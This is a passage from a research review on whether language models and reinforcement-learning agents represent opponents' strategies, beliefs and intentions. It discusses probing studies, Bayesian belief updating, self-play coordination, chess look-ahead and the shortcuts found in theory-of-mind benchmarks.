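| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Plays at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

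Reasoning raised the model's accuracy at recognising the cooperative opponent from near zero to 88%, so a report given without reasoning can badly understate what a model can infer. Reasoning did not help with the copying opponent, which looked more and more like one that always defects as rounds of mutual defection accumulated. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final answer about this opponent was wrong, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning. The low scores in other rows are partly unavoidable because, until the model defects, an opponent that retaliates after the first defection is indistinguishable from one that always cooperates.

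### Could the probe be doing the inference?

A probe might decode an opponent's strategy by adding up the moves the model has merely copied into its activations. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt: the payoffs, every past move, the round number and, where relevant, the descriptions of the two possible opponents. They ran this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B in the matrix games.

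This raw-input baseline predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. That makes sense, because the strategy is nearly the same as the share of past moves that were A, which a linear predictor can estimate. The baseline did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better than chance on both.

The opponent's type is harder because the meaning of each move depends on the two descriptions. Suppose the first type plays A with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. After n_A moves of A and n_B moves of B, the evidence for the first type is

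n_A × ln(p₁/p₂) + n_B × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))

A run of As is evidence for the first type if p₁ is larger and for the second if p₂ is larger. No fixed weight on the number of As works in both cases, just as no weighted sum of what the statement describes and what Noor sees can give her belief. The probe's success therefore suggests that Llama had already combined the moves with the descriptions.

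A further analysis supports this. The researchers measured how much each layer's activations shorten a coded message containing the correct labels. The message is longer when a probe needs more examples to become accurate. Activations from the early layers did not shorten it. In Llama, the reduction peaked at layer 40 of 80, where the message was shorter by a factor of 1.85. The peak factor was 1.82 for Qwen3 and only 1.20 for gpt-oss.

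The baseline does not show that training taught the model to make this combination. Networks with random weights also mix their inputs in nonlinear ways, so an untrained copy of Llama would be a useful comparison. The other two games have no raw-input baseline. In poker, a probe could do fairly well by associating large bets with high cards, even if the model had inferred nothing about its opponents.

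The equilibrium result is limited evidence about how the model represents opponents. The opponent's payoffs in those games were always the negatives of the model's, so the model could work out the equilibrium without considering the opponent's payoffs separately. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four models on games in which the players' payoffs were not always opposed. The models played one round of each of the 144 two-by-two games that differ in how each player ranks the four outcomes, with both players' payoffs in the prompt. Probes could decode which action the model's own payoffs favoured, but they could not decode above chance which action the opponent's payoffs favoured.

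The two studies differ in ways that could affect their results. Ferraz and colleagues probed the last layer, where information the model does not need for its answer may have faded, and 144 games is a small sample. Still, the evidence so far is much better for information about what an opponent has done than about what the opponent wants.

### Adding steps to the inference

Sobotka and colleagues made the opponent's type harder to infer in two stages. The examples come from their prompts:

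| Steps | How the two types differ | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first plays A 28% of the time, the second 63% | Compare the opponent's past moves with two strategies |
| Two | The first plays A in 50% of blue rounds and 82% of red ones, the second in 80% and 5% | Do this separately for blue and red rounds, then combine the results |
| Three | Each has a different payoff table | Work out the equilibrium strategy for each table, then compare the moves with both |

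With one step, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it either stayed level or dropped further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so it probably didn't happen just because the information had become nonlinear.

Some of this decline could come from the games themselves, since some pairs of opponents are harder to tell apart even for a perfect reasoner. In the one-step example, a perfect reasoner would identify the opponent's type about 92% of the time after 15 rounds. In the three-step example, the payoff tables give equilibrium strategies that are closer together, at about 51% and 70% A, so the same reasoner would be right only 78% of the time.

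That cannot explain the first drop. The two-step example is easier for a perfect reasoner because the types behave so differently in red rounds. If about half the rounds were red, a perfect reasoner would identify the type correctly more than 99% of the time. The models did worse despite having better evidence, which suggests they struggled to combine the steps. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, reported the type more accurately with two steps than with one.

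### Updating a belief from one round to the next

A model could identify an opponent correctly at the end of a game and still update its beliefs badly after each move. Sobotka and colleagues therefore examined individual updates using the *Bayesian coherence coefficient*, which measures how closely changes in belief follow Bayes' theorem.

In the one-step game, the theorem gives a simple rule. When the opponent makes move a, the log-odds that it is the first type rather than the second should change by

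Λ = ln(π₁(a)/π₂(a))

where π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that each type makes that move. If b is the decoded probability of the first type, the change that actually occurs is

Δ = ln(b_new/(1 − b_new)) − ln(b_old/(1 − b_old))

Suppose the opponent from the one-step example plays B and then A, and both beliefs start at 0.50. The decoded beliefs here are invented:

| Move | Expected update Λ | Bayesian belief in the first type | Decoded belief | Observed update Δ |
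|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | ln(0.72/0.37) = +0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | +0.49 |
| A | ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81 | 0.46 | 0.53 | −0.37 |

Both observed updates are in the right direction but too small. The coefficient is the correlation between Δ and Λ over many games, calculated separately for each round. A model whose updates were always half the correct size would still score 1, so the researchers also report the slope of the line relating Δ and Λ, which would be 0.5 in that case.

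In the early rounds, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than reported ones, and Llama's updates in the matrix games were about the right size. The coefficient for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by turn 3 in poker and The Chameleon. The updates also became too small.

The researchers interpret this as a loss of coherence over longer interactions. One possible cause is that the models track the share of past moves that were A and match it to the most similar type. The most that a single move can change this share falls from 50 percentage points at the second move to 5 at the twentieth. Under Bayes' theorem, by contrast, an A in round 20 shifts the log-odds as much as an A in round 2. A model that relied on the share would therefore react less to later moves, and noise in the probe's output would obscure these small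 changes.

In poker and The Chameleon, the opponents have no stated strategy, so the researchers could not calculate the expected update from one. They asked the opposing copy of the model how likely it would be to make the observed move with each possible card, or to give the observed clue if it were the chameleon. A player would therefore score well by assuming that its opponents behave as it does. That assumption is correct when copies play each other, but a high score would not show that the player could interpret a person's bets.

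*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced the coefficient and applied it to the output probabilities of base models from five families. In one item, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", and the test measures how this changes the model's estimate of whether the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen. Scores ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with 15 billion parameters, and every model's updates were too small. Pretraining alone can therefore move a model's estimates in roughly the right direction, including estimates of another person's tastes.

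### From belief to action

To test whether the models use the decoded variables, Sobotka and colleagues steered them along the probes' weights. They compared the steered model's move probabilities with those it gave for a prompt from a game where the target belief was true. In the matrix games, steering brought the two sets of probabilities closer together in about 70% of trials (chance is 50%). In poker, the result for gpt-oss was about 50%. It was also at chance in The Chameleon, but the steering direction there came from the untrained word comparison that had performed poorly as a probe.

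The 70% figure is how often play moved towards the target by any amount. Some of that movement may come from the answer letters themselves, because the opponent's moves and the model's own moves are both called A and B. A direction meaning "the opponent plays A" could partly be a direction for producing the letter A. When Ferraz and colleagues steered along the direction for the model's own incentive, they controlled for this by first removing the component that favoured either answer letter. In the two Qwen2.5 models, this removed most of the effect at layer 79 but left it largely intact at layer 65.

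A second test, which required no steering, compared the model's play with the *best response* to each decoded belief, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Suppose the model earns 8 for playing A against A, 2 for A against B, 4 for B against A and 5 for B against B. If the decoded belief is that the opponent plays A 60% of the time, the best response is A, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6, compared with 4.4 for B. If the decoded belief is 20%, the best response is B, by 4.8 to 3.2. The researchers found that the best response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of matrix games.

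That percentage exaggerates the problem because the researchers scored the model's own play by its probabilities for both moves, so a model that gave the best move a 99% chance would still count as having room to improve. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have earned about 98%.

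Most of this loss probably has little to do with the opponent. In the researchers' sample prompt, A earns the model 4.2 or 4.4 and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are random, one action dominates the other in this way in half of all games. We can also work out how well a player would do by ignoring the history and assuming that the opponent is equally likely to play A or B. Let X be the advantage of A over B when the opponent plays A, Y the advantage when the opponent plays B, and p the opponent's probability of playing A. Payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 10, and if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gains over random play are:

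- perfect knowledge of the opponent: ½ E|pX + (1 − p)Y| ≈ 1.35 points
- no knowledge of the opponent: ¼ E|X + Y| ≈ 1.17 points

A player who knew nothing about the opponent could thus earn about 87% of the possible improvement. Llama earned 34%, so it was often failing to compare the payoffs in the prompt, which it must do before a belief about the opponent can help much. The evidence for a gap between belief and action is sound, but in these games the gap mostly reflects a weakness in choosing moves, not a specific failure to use a model of the opponent.

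A preference for one letter accounts for part of that weakness. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' play more than leaving the belief implicit did, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs.

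A model can also play well when its opponent can't be decoded accurately. When the researchers gave Llama the payoffs in all three versions of the type task, it chose a best response 94% of the time in the three-step version, where its decoded beliefs about the type were least accurate. They suggest that it may have relied directly on the payoffs and the history. The scoring may also have been lenient, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays a mixed equilibrium strategy in this kind of game. In the three-step example, A and B each earn an average of 6.14 points against the second type, so either could count as a best response.

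Similar gaps appear in other settings. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss 20B navigate a grid with a key and a locked door, but no opponent. Probes could decode whether the model had the key, yet it sometimes walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected its moves, whereas editing its activations gave only limited control. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that final agreements in simulated car sales depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued.

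Newer models act on their beliefs more reliably. For GPT-5.4 mini, playing the best response to its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### Opponent information without training on the games

The three main models were instruction-tuned, and that training may have included games. Sobotka and colleagues therefore repeated the matrix-game probes on the base versions of Qwen3 8B and 14B. The base version of the 32B model is not public. As in the main models, the base models' decoded beliefs were more accurate than their reported ones in most cases, and accuracy generally fell as the researchers added steps.

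The researchers ran the raw-input baseline only for comparison with Llama, but it is useful here too. It uses only the prompt, and a program generated the histories, so its failure to predict the opponent's type should apply to any model that reads the same games. If a probe on a base model predicts the type above chance, that model has probably combined the history with the descriptions without instruction tuning or practice at the game.

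Opponent variables are therefore decodable in models that were not trained on these games, and in the matrix games they were already partly decodable after pretraining. Finding the same variables in a model after self-play would not show that self-play created them. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small GPT-2-style model on two million simulated poker hands and could decode the strength of a player's own hand. They did not test for opponents' cards, so their work does not show what a model learns about opponents from the game alone.

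A language model may inherit the ability to track an opponent without inheriting a model of people. Estimating how often an opponent plays A is much like estimating how often any symbol appears in a sequence, which is useful for predicting all kinds of text. Researchers could test for this by telling the model in half the games that a machine produces the As and Bs. If a probe fitted to one half worked equally well on the other, the model would probably be using a general method for tracking frequencies.

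Expectations about other players may be more specifically social. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made one steering vector for altruistic behaviour by Qwen2.5-7B and another for its expectation that others will be altruistic. The second vector had a larger effect than the first on the model's predictions of what another player would give it. This suggests that the model partly separates its own tendencies from those it expects in others, although the difference could also come from the wording of the examples used to make each vector. Self-play might weaken this separation, because a model playing against a copy of itself can predict its opponent from its own tendencies.

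Training can also change how a model uses information without making that information easier to decode. Ferraz and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of one Qwen2.5 model, which made the same choice in 96% of cases. Probes ranked the games by the model's own incentive about equally well in both versions, with scores of 0.85 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. But the strength of the internal signal helped predict the model's choices only in the tuned version, even after accounting for the actual payoffs. If self-play had a similar effect on information about opponents, a probe's accuracy would barely change with training, even though the model had begun to rely on that information.

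## Agents trained only by reinforcement learning

An agent that starts from random weights and learns only by playing cannot have learned a model of people from human text. If a probe can decode another player's goal from such an agent but not from an untrained copy, the agent learned to encode that information during training.

### Predicting where a teammate will go

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents on a cooperative task. The agents move around a flat space with three landmarks and get the most reward when each landmark has an agent close to it and nobody collides. They can't communicate, so each has to head for a landmark that the others will leave free.

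At every time step, an agent receives 14 numbers giving its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. Two hidden layers of 128 units turn these numbers into a movement. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers recorded another 4,000 and fitted a linear probe at each of the 25 time steps to predict which landmark each agent would end up covering.

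The probe predicted another agent's final landmark from the first hidden layer with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It did better than chance even at the first time step, and it improved during the episode. Accuracy was lower for the second hidden layer, perhaps because that layer has more to do with choosing a movement, and the movements revealed almost nothing about the other agents' destinations.

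A probe on the 14 input numbers also did worse than the probe on the first hidden layer. This comparison serves the same purpose as the raw-input baseline for Llama in the matrix games. The agents have no memory, so the hidden layer cannot contain information that the input lacks, but it makes information about destinations easier for a linear probe to read.

This result does not show that training was responsible. Even a hidden layer with random weights might make it easier to decode which landmark is nearest to an agent, and the paper reports no untrained network for comparison. "Intention" is also a strong word for what the probe decodes, since an agent sees where its teammates are but not which way they are moving. The researchers did not alter the activations either, so we don't know whether the agents use this information.

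### Habits that fit only the training partners

Those probe results come from a modified training method. Under the standard method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. To see how these agents coped with strangers, the researchers paired each one with two scripted agents that always went straight to a fixed landmark, leaving one landmark free. The table shows one training run, and the other runs had a similar pattern:

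| Agent | Covers landmark 1 with training partners | Covers landmark 2 | Covers landmark 3 | Team succeeds with scripted partners when landmark 1 is free | When landmark 2 is free | When landmark 3 is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The left half counts only the 48% of episodes in which the three trained agents covered all the landmarks. With scripted partners, every agent succeeded more than 48% of the time when its favourite landmark was free, and almost always failed when its least favourite was. The agents could therefore work with unfamiliar partners, but failed when those partners broke the division of labour the agents had learned.

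The best remedy was to shuffle the agents' positions in each other's inputs at the start of every episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner's habits. Agents trained this way succeeded about as often with scripted partners as with each other. Training several different agents for each position improved results among trained agents but did not close the gap between scripted and trained partners.

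Agent 3 may fail because it wrongly expects its partners to leave landmark 3 free, or it may go there regardless of what it expects. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations. A probe could help if researchers fitted it on episodes with the training partners and then applied it to episodes with the scripted ones. If the probe kept predicting the training partners' favourites, the agent's representation of its partners would be out of date.

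### Flags and hidden cards

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. The agents received only the screen pixels and the points they scored. At several stages of training, the researchers fitted probes for 200 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent had the flag or would soon be in the opponent's base.

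Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by facts about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Facts about tagging opponents and the teammate's situation came later. After about 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit indicated it. Because the researchers fitted new probes at each stage, this is good evidence that play produced the information. However, these facts describe the state of the game, and none of the paper's examples is an opponent's plan or belief.

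*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) tested whether an agent that plays Indian Rummy represents its opponent's hidden cards. Each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them into sets and sequences by drawing and discarding. A player can draw the top card of the discard pile, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck. Mohan fitted a linear probe to the agent's last shared layer to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. Of the 13 cards that the probe rated most likely, about six were in the opponent's hand (47.2%). Card counting, which treats every unseen card as equally likely, found about five (37.3%).

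Mohan concludes that the network models the opponent's hand, but card counting is too weak a baseline to establish this. The agent's input includes a list of the cards the opponent has drawn from the discard pile. Those cards are likely to be in the opponent's hand, but card counting gives them no extra weight. A probe could therefore beat card counting just by recovering that list from the network's activations. Comparison with a probe on the raw input, like the one Matiisen and colleagues used, would show how much the network's processing adds to the probe's accuracy.

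The agent was also not trained by reinforcement learning alone, because it began by imitating a scripted player that tracks its opponent's draws and discards. A version trained without imitation eventually played about as well, but Mohan did not report probing it.

### Chess networks and the opponent's reply

The best evidence that play can produce a representation of future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network learns from games the program plays against itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies a version with 109 million parameters, which had learned to match the results of a search program guided by an earlier network. The paper examines the network with search switched off. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

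They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a much smaller one did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the activation at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the best move, then patched activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. Patching the destination of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the 1st move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55.

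They also trained a probe to find the 3rd move's destination. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁ + c

where h_y is the activation at y, h₁ is the activation at the 1st move's destination, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. The probe is more flexible than a linear one because it multiplies two activations together. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. That control is what the studies of landmarks and rummy lack, and it shows that training made the difference.

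The evidence about the opponent's move is weaker. Patching the 2nd move's destination did not have a comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the 1st move look worse. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer puzzles, where probes located the opponent's 2nd and 4th moves with high accuracy. Some of the accuracy for the 2nd move comes from the board itself, since a probe on a random network also did fairly well. Patching again had no significant direct effect for either move. Probes can decode the opponent's replies, but neither study shows that the network uses them.

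Even if the network uses them, it may not have a separate model of the opponent. Both players see the whole board, and the network always receives it from the perspective of the player to move, so it learns to choose moves for both sides. Like the language models that played poker against copies of themselves, it can predict the opponent's reply from what it would do itself.

A future move can also affect the network's output without determining it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The evidence for look-ahead was much the same in these puzzles. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering against this recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

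### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues saw habits like those of the landmark agents when their Overcooked agents played with people. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their play depended on movement in one direction at each stage of the task, and they kept colliding with people who came the other way. The people learned to work around these habits, which may be why the agents did less badly with people than with the simulated human.

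Each of the 60 participants played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. Agents trained with a model that imitated human players did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. This advantage was not quite statistically significant across all games (p = 0.06), but it became significant after the researchers removed games in which people seemed not to be cooperating.

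The researchers also used each agent's own choices to predict its human partner's next action, and the self-play agents' choices were poor predictors. This shows that people play differently from those agents, but not what the agents' activations contain, because an agent could represent a partner's habits without sharing them.

Later methods mostly change the training partners. One approach trains a pool of partners by self-play, then trains a new agent to work with all of them. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where this fails. Onion soup is the efficient choice there, so every partner in the pool makes it, and the resulting agent ruins the plans of a person who prefers tomato soup. The paper adds partners with different preferences, including inefficient ones.

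*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents with partners chosen to follow different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its method was the only one tested that scored higher on average with people than an expert human partner did. The convention that ordinary self-play would have produced suited only half of the situations where conventions mattered. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might also force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners and reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included 73 people.

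These studies measured scores and did not probe the agents. A better score could come from a more accurate model of the partner or from a strategy that works with almost any partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives an agent an explicit partner model, a separate network that predicts intentions such as picking up an onion. That network learned from labelled intentions, so it is not evidence that such a model emerges from play.

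An agent's poor fit with human players is harder to notice in competitive games. The Capture the Flag agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. But on one fixed map, two professional game testers learned the agents' preferred routes and could consistently beat the agents after six hours of practice. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

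### How to recognise an acquired opponent model

An opponent model learned through play should fit the training partners closely and be less accurate with partners who behave differently. But poor transfer alone is weak evidence that a model was learned this way, because transfer also depends on how varied the partners were. In the landmark task, shuffling partners largely removed the problem. An inherited model can also transfer badly, as the probes for characters' beliefs did when researchers inserted ten random tokens before the statement.

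A representation of something that only the training partners do would be stronger evidence. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No person would immediately understand this convention. If a probe found that meaning in a language model after self-play but not before, the model would probably not have learned it from human text.

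Probes for beliefs and intentions could also entirely miss a learned model of other agents. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) built agents that predict an opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. The most useful prediction varied by game, and in some games it was the agent's own rewards. An agent trained only to win might therefore represent how much an opponent will reduce its rewards without representing what the opponent wants.

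Small networks are a limited guide to language models. The landmark agents have about 19,000 weights each and the rummy agent has 580,000, while most of the language models in the earlier sections have billions. The more important difference is probably that these agents had to learn about other players from scratch, whereas a language model trained on games already has representations of people that it could reuse. The chess result shows that learning from self-play games can create a representation of future moves. However, experiments on networks that start from random weights cannot show whether training would build a new opponent model when an existing one already works fairly well.

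## What training on games and belief tasks does to behaviour

A language model can represent other people to some degree before it practises any game. If practice makes it win more often, it may be predicting its opponents better, or it may have found a way to win without predicting them. To tell which, researchers need to know what the opponent believes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs the researchers could look up.

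### Hide-and-seek with readable opponents

In each of 50 rounds, both players choose left or right at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The simplest learning program, ToM0, estimates how often the other player goes left. ToM1 assumes the other player is a ToM0 learner and predicts its choice on that basis. ToM2 allows for a player that reasons like either ToM0 or ToM1. In every round, the simulator tracks the opponent's belief b, which is the probability it assigns to the other player going left, and q, the probability that the opponent itself will go left.

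A player that relies on an opponent model gets from the history of the match to a move in three steps:

1. Forecast q from the moves and payoffs so far.
2. Find the best response to the forecast. For the seeker this is the side the opponent is more likely to choose, and for the hider it is the other side.
3. Make that move.

Suppose the model is the seeker, and the opponent expects it to look left with probability 0.7. The opponent will tend to hide on the right, so q, the probability of hiding on the left, might be 0.2, and the model should look right. Forecasts of 0.01 and 0.49 lead to the same move, because the move depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 0.5. A model can therefore make the correct move with a poor forecast, and it can also do so with no forecast.

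### Better payoffs without better beliefs

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce given answers. Xie and colleagues took 9,600 decisions from matches that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had played against six programs, and trained the model to produce the move that would have won each round. It then played new matches. If c is the share of rounds won, the payoff for a match is 50(2c − 1), so the payoffs against ToM2 convert directly into rounds won:

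| Role | Payoff before | Payoff after | Rounds won before | Rounds won after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | −13.5 | +2.3 | 36.5% | 52.3% |
| Hider | −14.4 | −1.2 | 35.6% | 48.8% |

These are large improvements, but they end close to zero. A player who tossed a coin would earn the same on average, because that wins about half the rounds against any opponent. The untrained model did much worse because ToM2 could anticipate its moves, so most of the gain could come from becoming harder to predict. Fine-tuning could cause this directly, because a model that can't predict which answer is correct learns to give both answers similar probabilities.

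The model was still predictable to at least one opponent, GPT-5.4, which was not among its training opponents. In those games it earned +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider.

Xie and colleagues questioned a second fine-tuned version of the model to find out what the training had done to its beliefs. This version wrote down the opponent's type and next move before choosing its own move, and it also earned more against ToM2 in both roles. On six ten-round histories, its reports of the opponent's belief b had a mean squared error of 0.0161 (typically off by 13 percentage points), compared with 0.0105 (10 points) for always answering 0.5. That constant answer is hard to beat in such short matches, because the opponent has seen little and its belief stays near 0.5. But further training with b among the correct answers only reduced the error to 0.0153.

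The same version's forecasts of q improved from an error of 0.168 to 0.131, still far worse than the constant's 0.052. Overconfidence could explain part of this, since a forecast of 0.99 has a large error when q is 0.6 but leads to the right move. It can't explain all of it, because within a match the forecasts tended to fall when q rose.

Training on q alone worked much better, as long as the prompt named the opponent's type and settings. The error on new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Without that information, the error rose to about 0.05. Further training, with the information left out of half the examples, lowered it to 0.034. Xie and colleagues tested these forecasts only on recorded matches, so we don't know whether they would help in live play.

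### Reinforcement learning at hide-and-seek

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on stored matches, starting from a fine-tuned version. Nearly half of the maximum reward was for predicting the opponent's next move, and most of the rest was for responding to it correctly. The table gives payoffs after 100 and 600 updates:

| Opponent | Seeker, 100 | Seeker, 600 | Hider, 100 | Hider, 600 |
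|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +29.6 | +38.3 | +25.1 | +33.4 |
| ToM2 | −1.8 | +1.0 | −2.8 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −14.1 | −8.6 | −7.3 | −17.5 |

The best results are against a program that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. A payoff of +38.3 means winning 88% of rounds, but this doesn't require predicting the opponent, because a player that alternates between left and right wins every round after the first. Suppose the model is the seeker and has just looked left. If the opponent hid on the right, it won and will stay there. If it hid on the left, it lost and will move to the right. Either way, the model should look right next. Switching sides also wins when the model is the hider.

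One untrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, may have done this. In one role, it earned 48 points in all 20 of its matches against this opponent, the score a player gets by losing the first round and alternating from then on.

The researchers have no results for the starting version under matching conditions, so the table can't show how much of the final performance came from reinforcement learning. It does show that 500 further updates made the hider more vulnerable to GPT-5.4.

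A model's payoff can improve while its predictions get worse. In a smaller run that rewarded beliefs and forecasts as well as moves, the seeker's payoff rose from −13.7 to −4.3 over 25 updates, while its accuracy at predicting the opponent's next move fell from 70% to 60%. At 70% accuracy, a seeker that always acted on its predictions would have earned about +20, so the model initially left most of its predictive ability unused. The run had only six test matches per role, and the hider's payoff fell, so it is an illustration and not a general result.

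### Beliefs supplied and beliefs inferred

GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and it has a different difficulty. When Xie and colleagues asked it to report the opponent's belief from the history alone, its error was 0.027, about twice that of the constant guess. The history did contain useful information, because a predictor given the same histories forecast q with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, though the predictor had the advantage of training on separate matches.

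The researchers then put a belief into the prompt and asked for a forecast and a move. GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when given its own earlier report, and in 52 when given the simulator's true value. Beliefs taken from unrelated matches led to worse moves than true beliefs did, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, but the supplied number leaves it little to infer. A seeker that knows its opponent expects it to look on the left needs only one more step to conclude that the opponent will hide on the right. The hard part is inferring the belief from past moves, and GPT-5.4 did badly when it had to report a belief from the history.

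### Training on questions about beliefs

Researchers can also train a model by rewarding it for correctly answering questions about beliefs. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 3,200 questions, mostly in the style of Hi-ToM, a dataset of stories in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave. A first-order question asks where Oliver thinks the tangerine is, and a fourth-order question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is.

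The best model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 84.5%. On fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data, it rose from 18% to 94.5%. Even the smallest model went from 24% to 86% on those questions.

Lu and colleagues suspected that the datasets contained patterns that made reasoning unnecessary. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM almost doubled, and supervised fine-tuning on answers without reasoning worked about as well as reinforcement learning. However, the larger models still wrote coherent reasoning, which helped another model answer the same questions.

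Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether such gains carry over to different stories. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on three datasets, separately and in combination, and tested it on a fourth, OpenToM. Before this training, the model scored 59.2% on OpenToM when prompted to reason.

| Training dataset | Accuracy on it before | Accuracy on it after | Accuracy on OpenToM after |
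|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 27.0% | 91.5% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |

Combining the datasets did not help either. Models that had learned to answer FANToM's yes-or-no questions about a conversation were still hardly better than the untrained model at listing which characters knew a fact from it.

After training on first-, second- and third-order questions from Hi-ToM, the model scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those orders and 94% on the unseen fourth order. Accuracy rose with each order, even though following four nested beliefs should be harder than following one, as it was for the untrained model. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned a regularity in how the stories were written.

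*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified a shortcut in Hi-ToM. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. In a sample story, Olivia moves a tangerine to a blue pantry and leaves, then Chloe leaves, then Oliver, and then Lily moves the tangerine to a red bottle. The answer to the fourth-order question about Oliver, Chloe, Lily and Avery is "blue pantry", where the tangerine was when Oliver first left. The rule ignores the other three people. It is right 95% of the time overall and 99% of the time on third- and fourth-order questions, which would explain why accuracy rose with difficulty.

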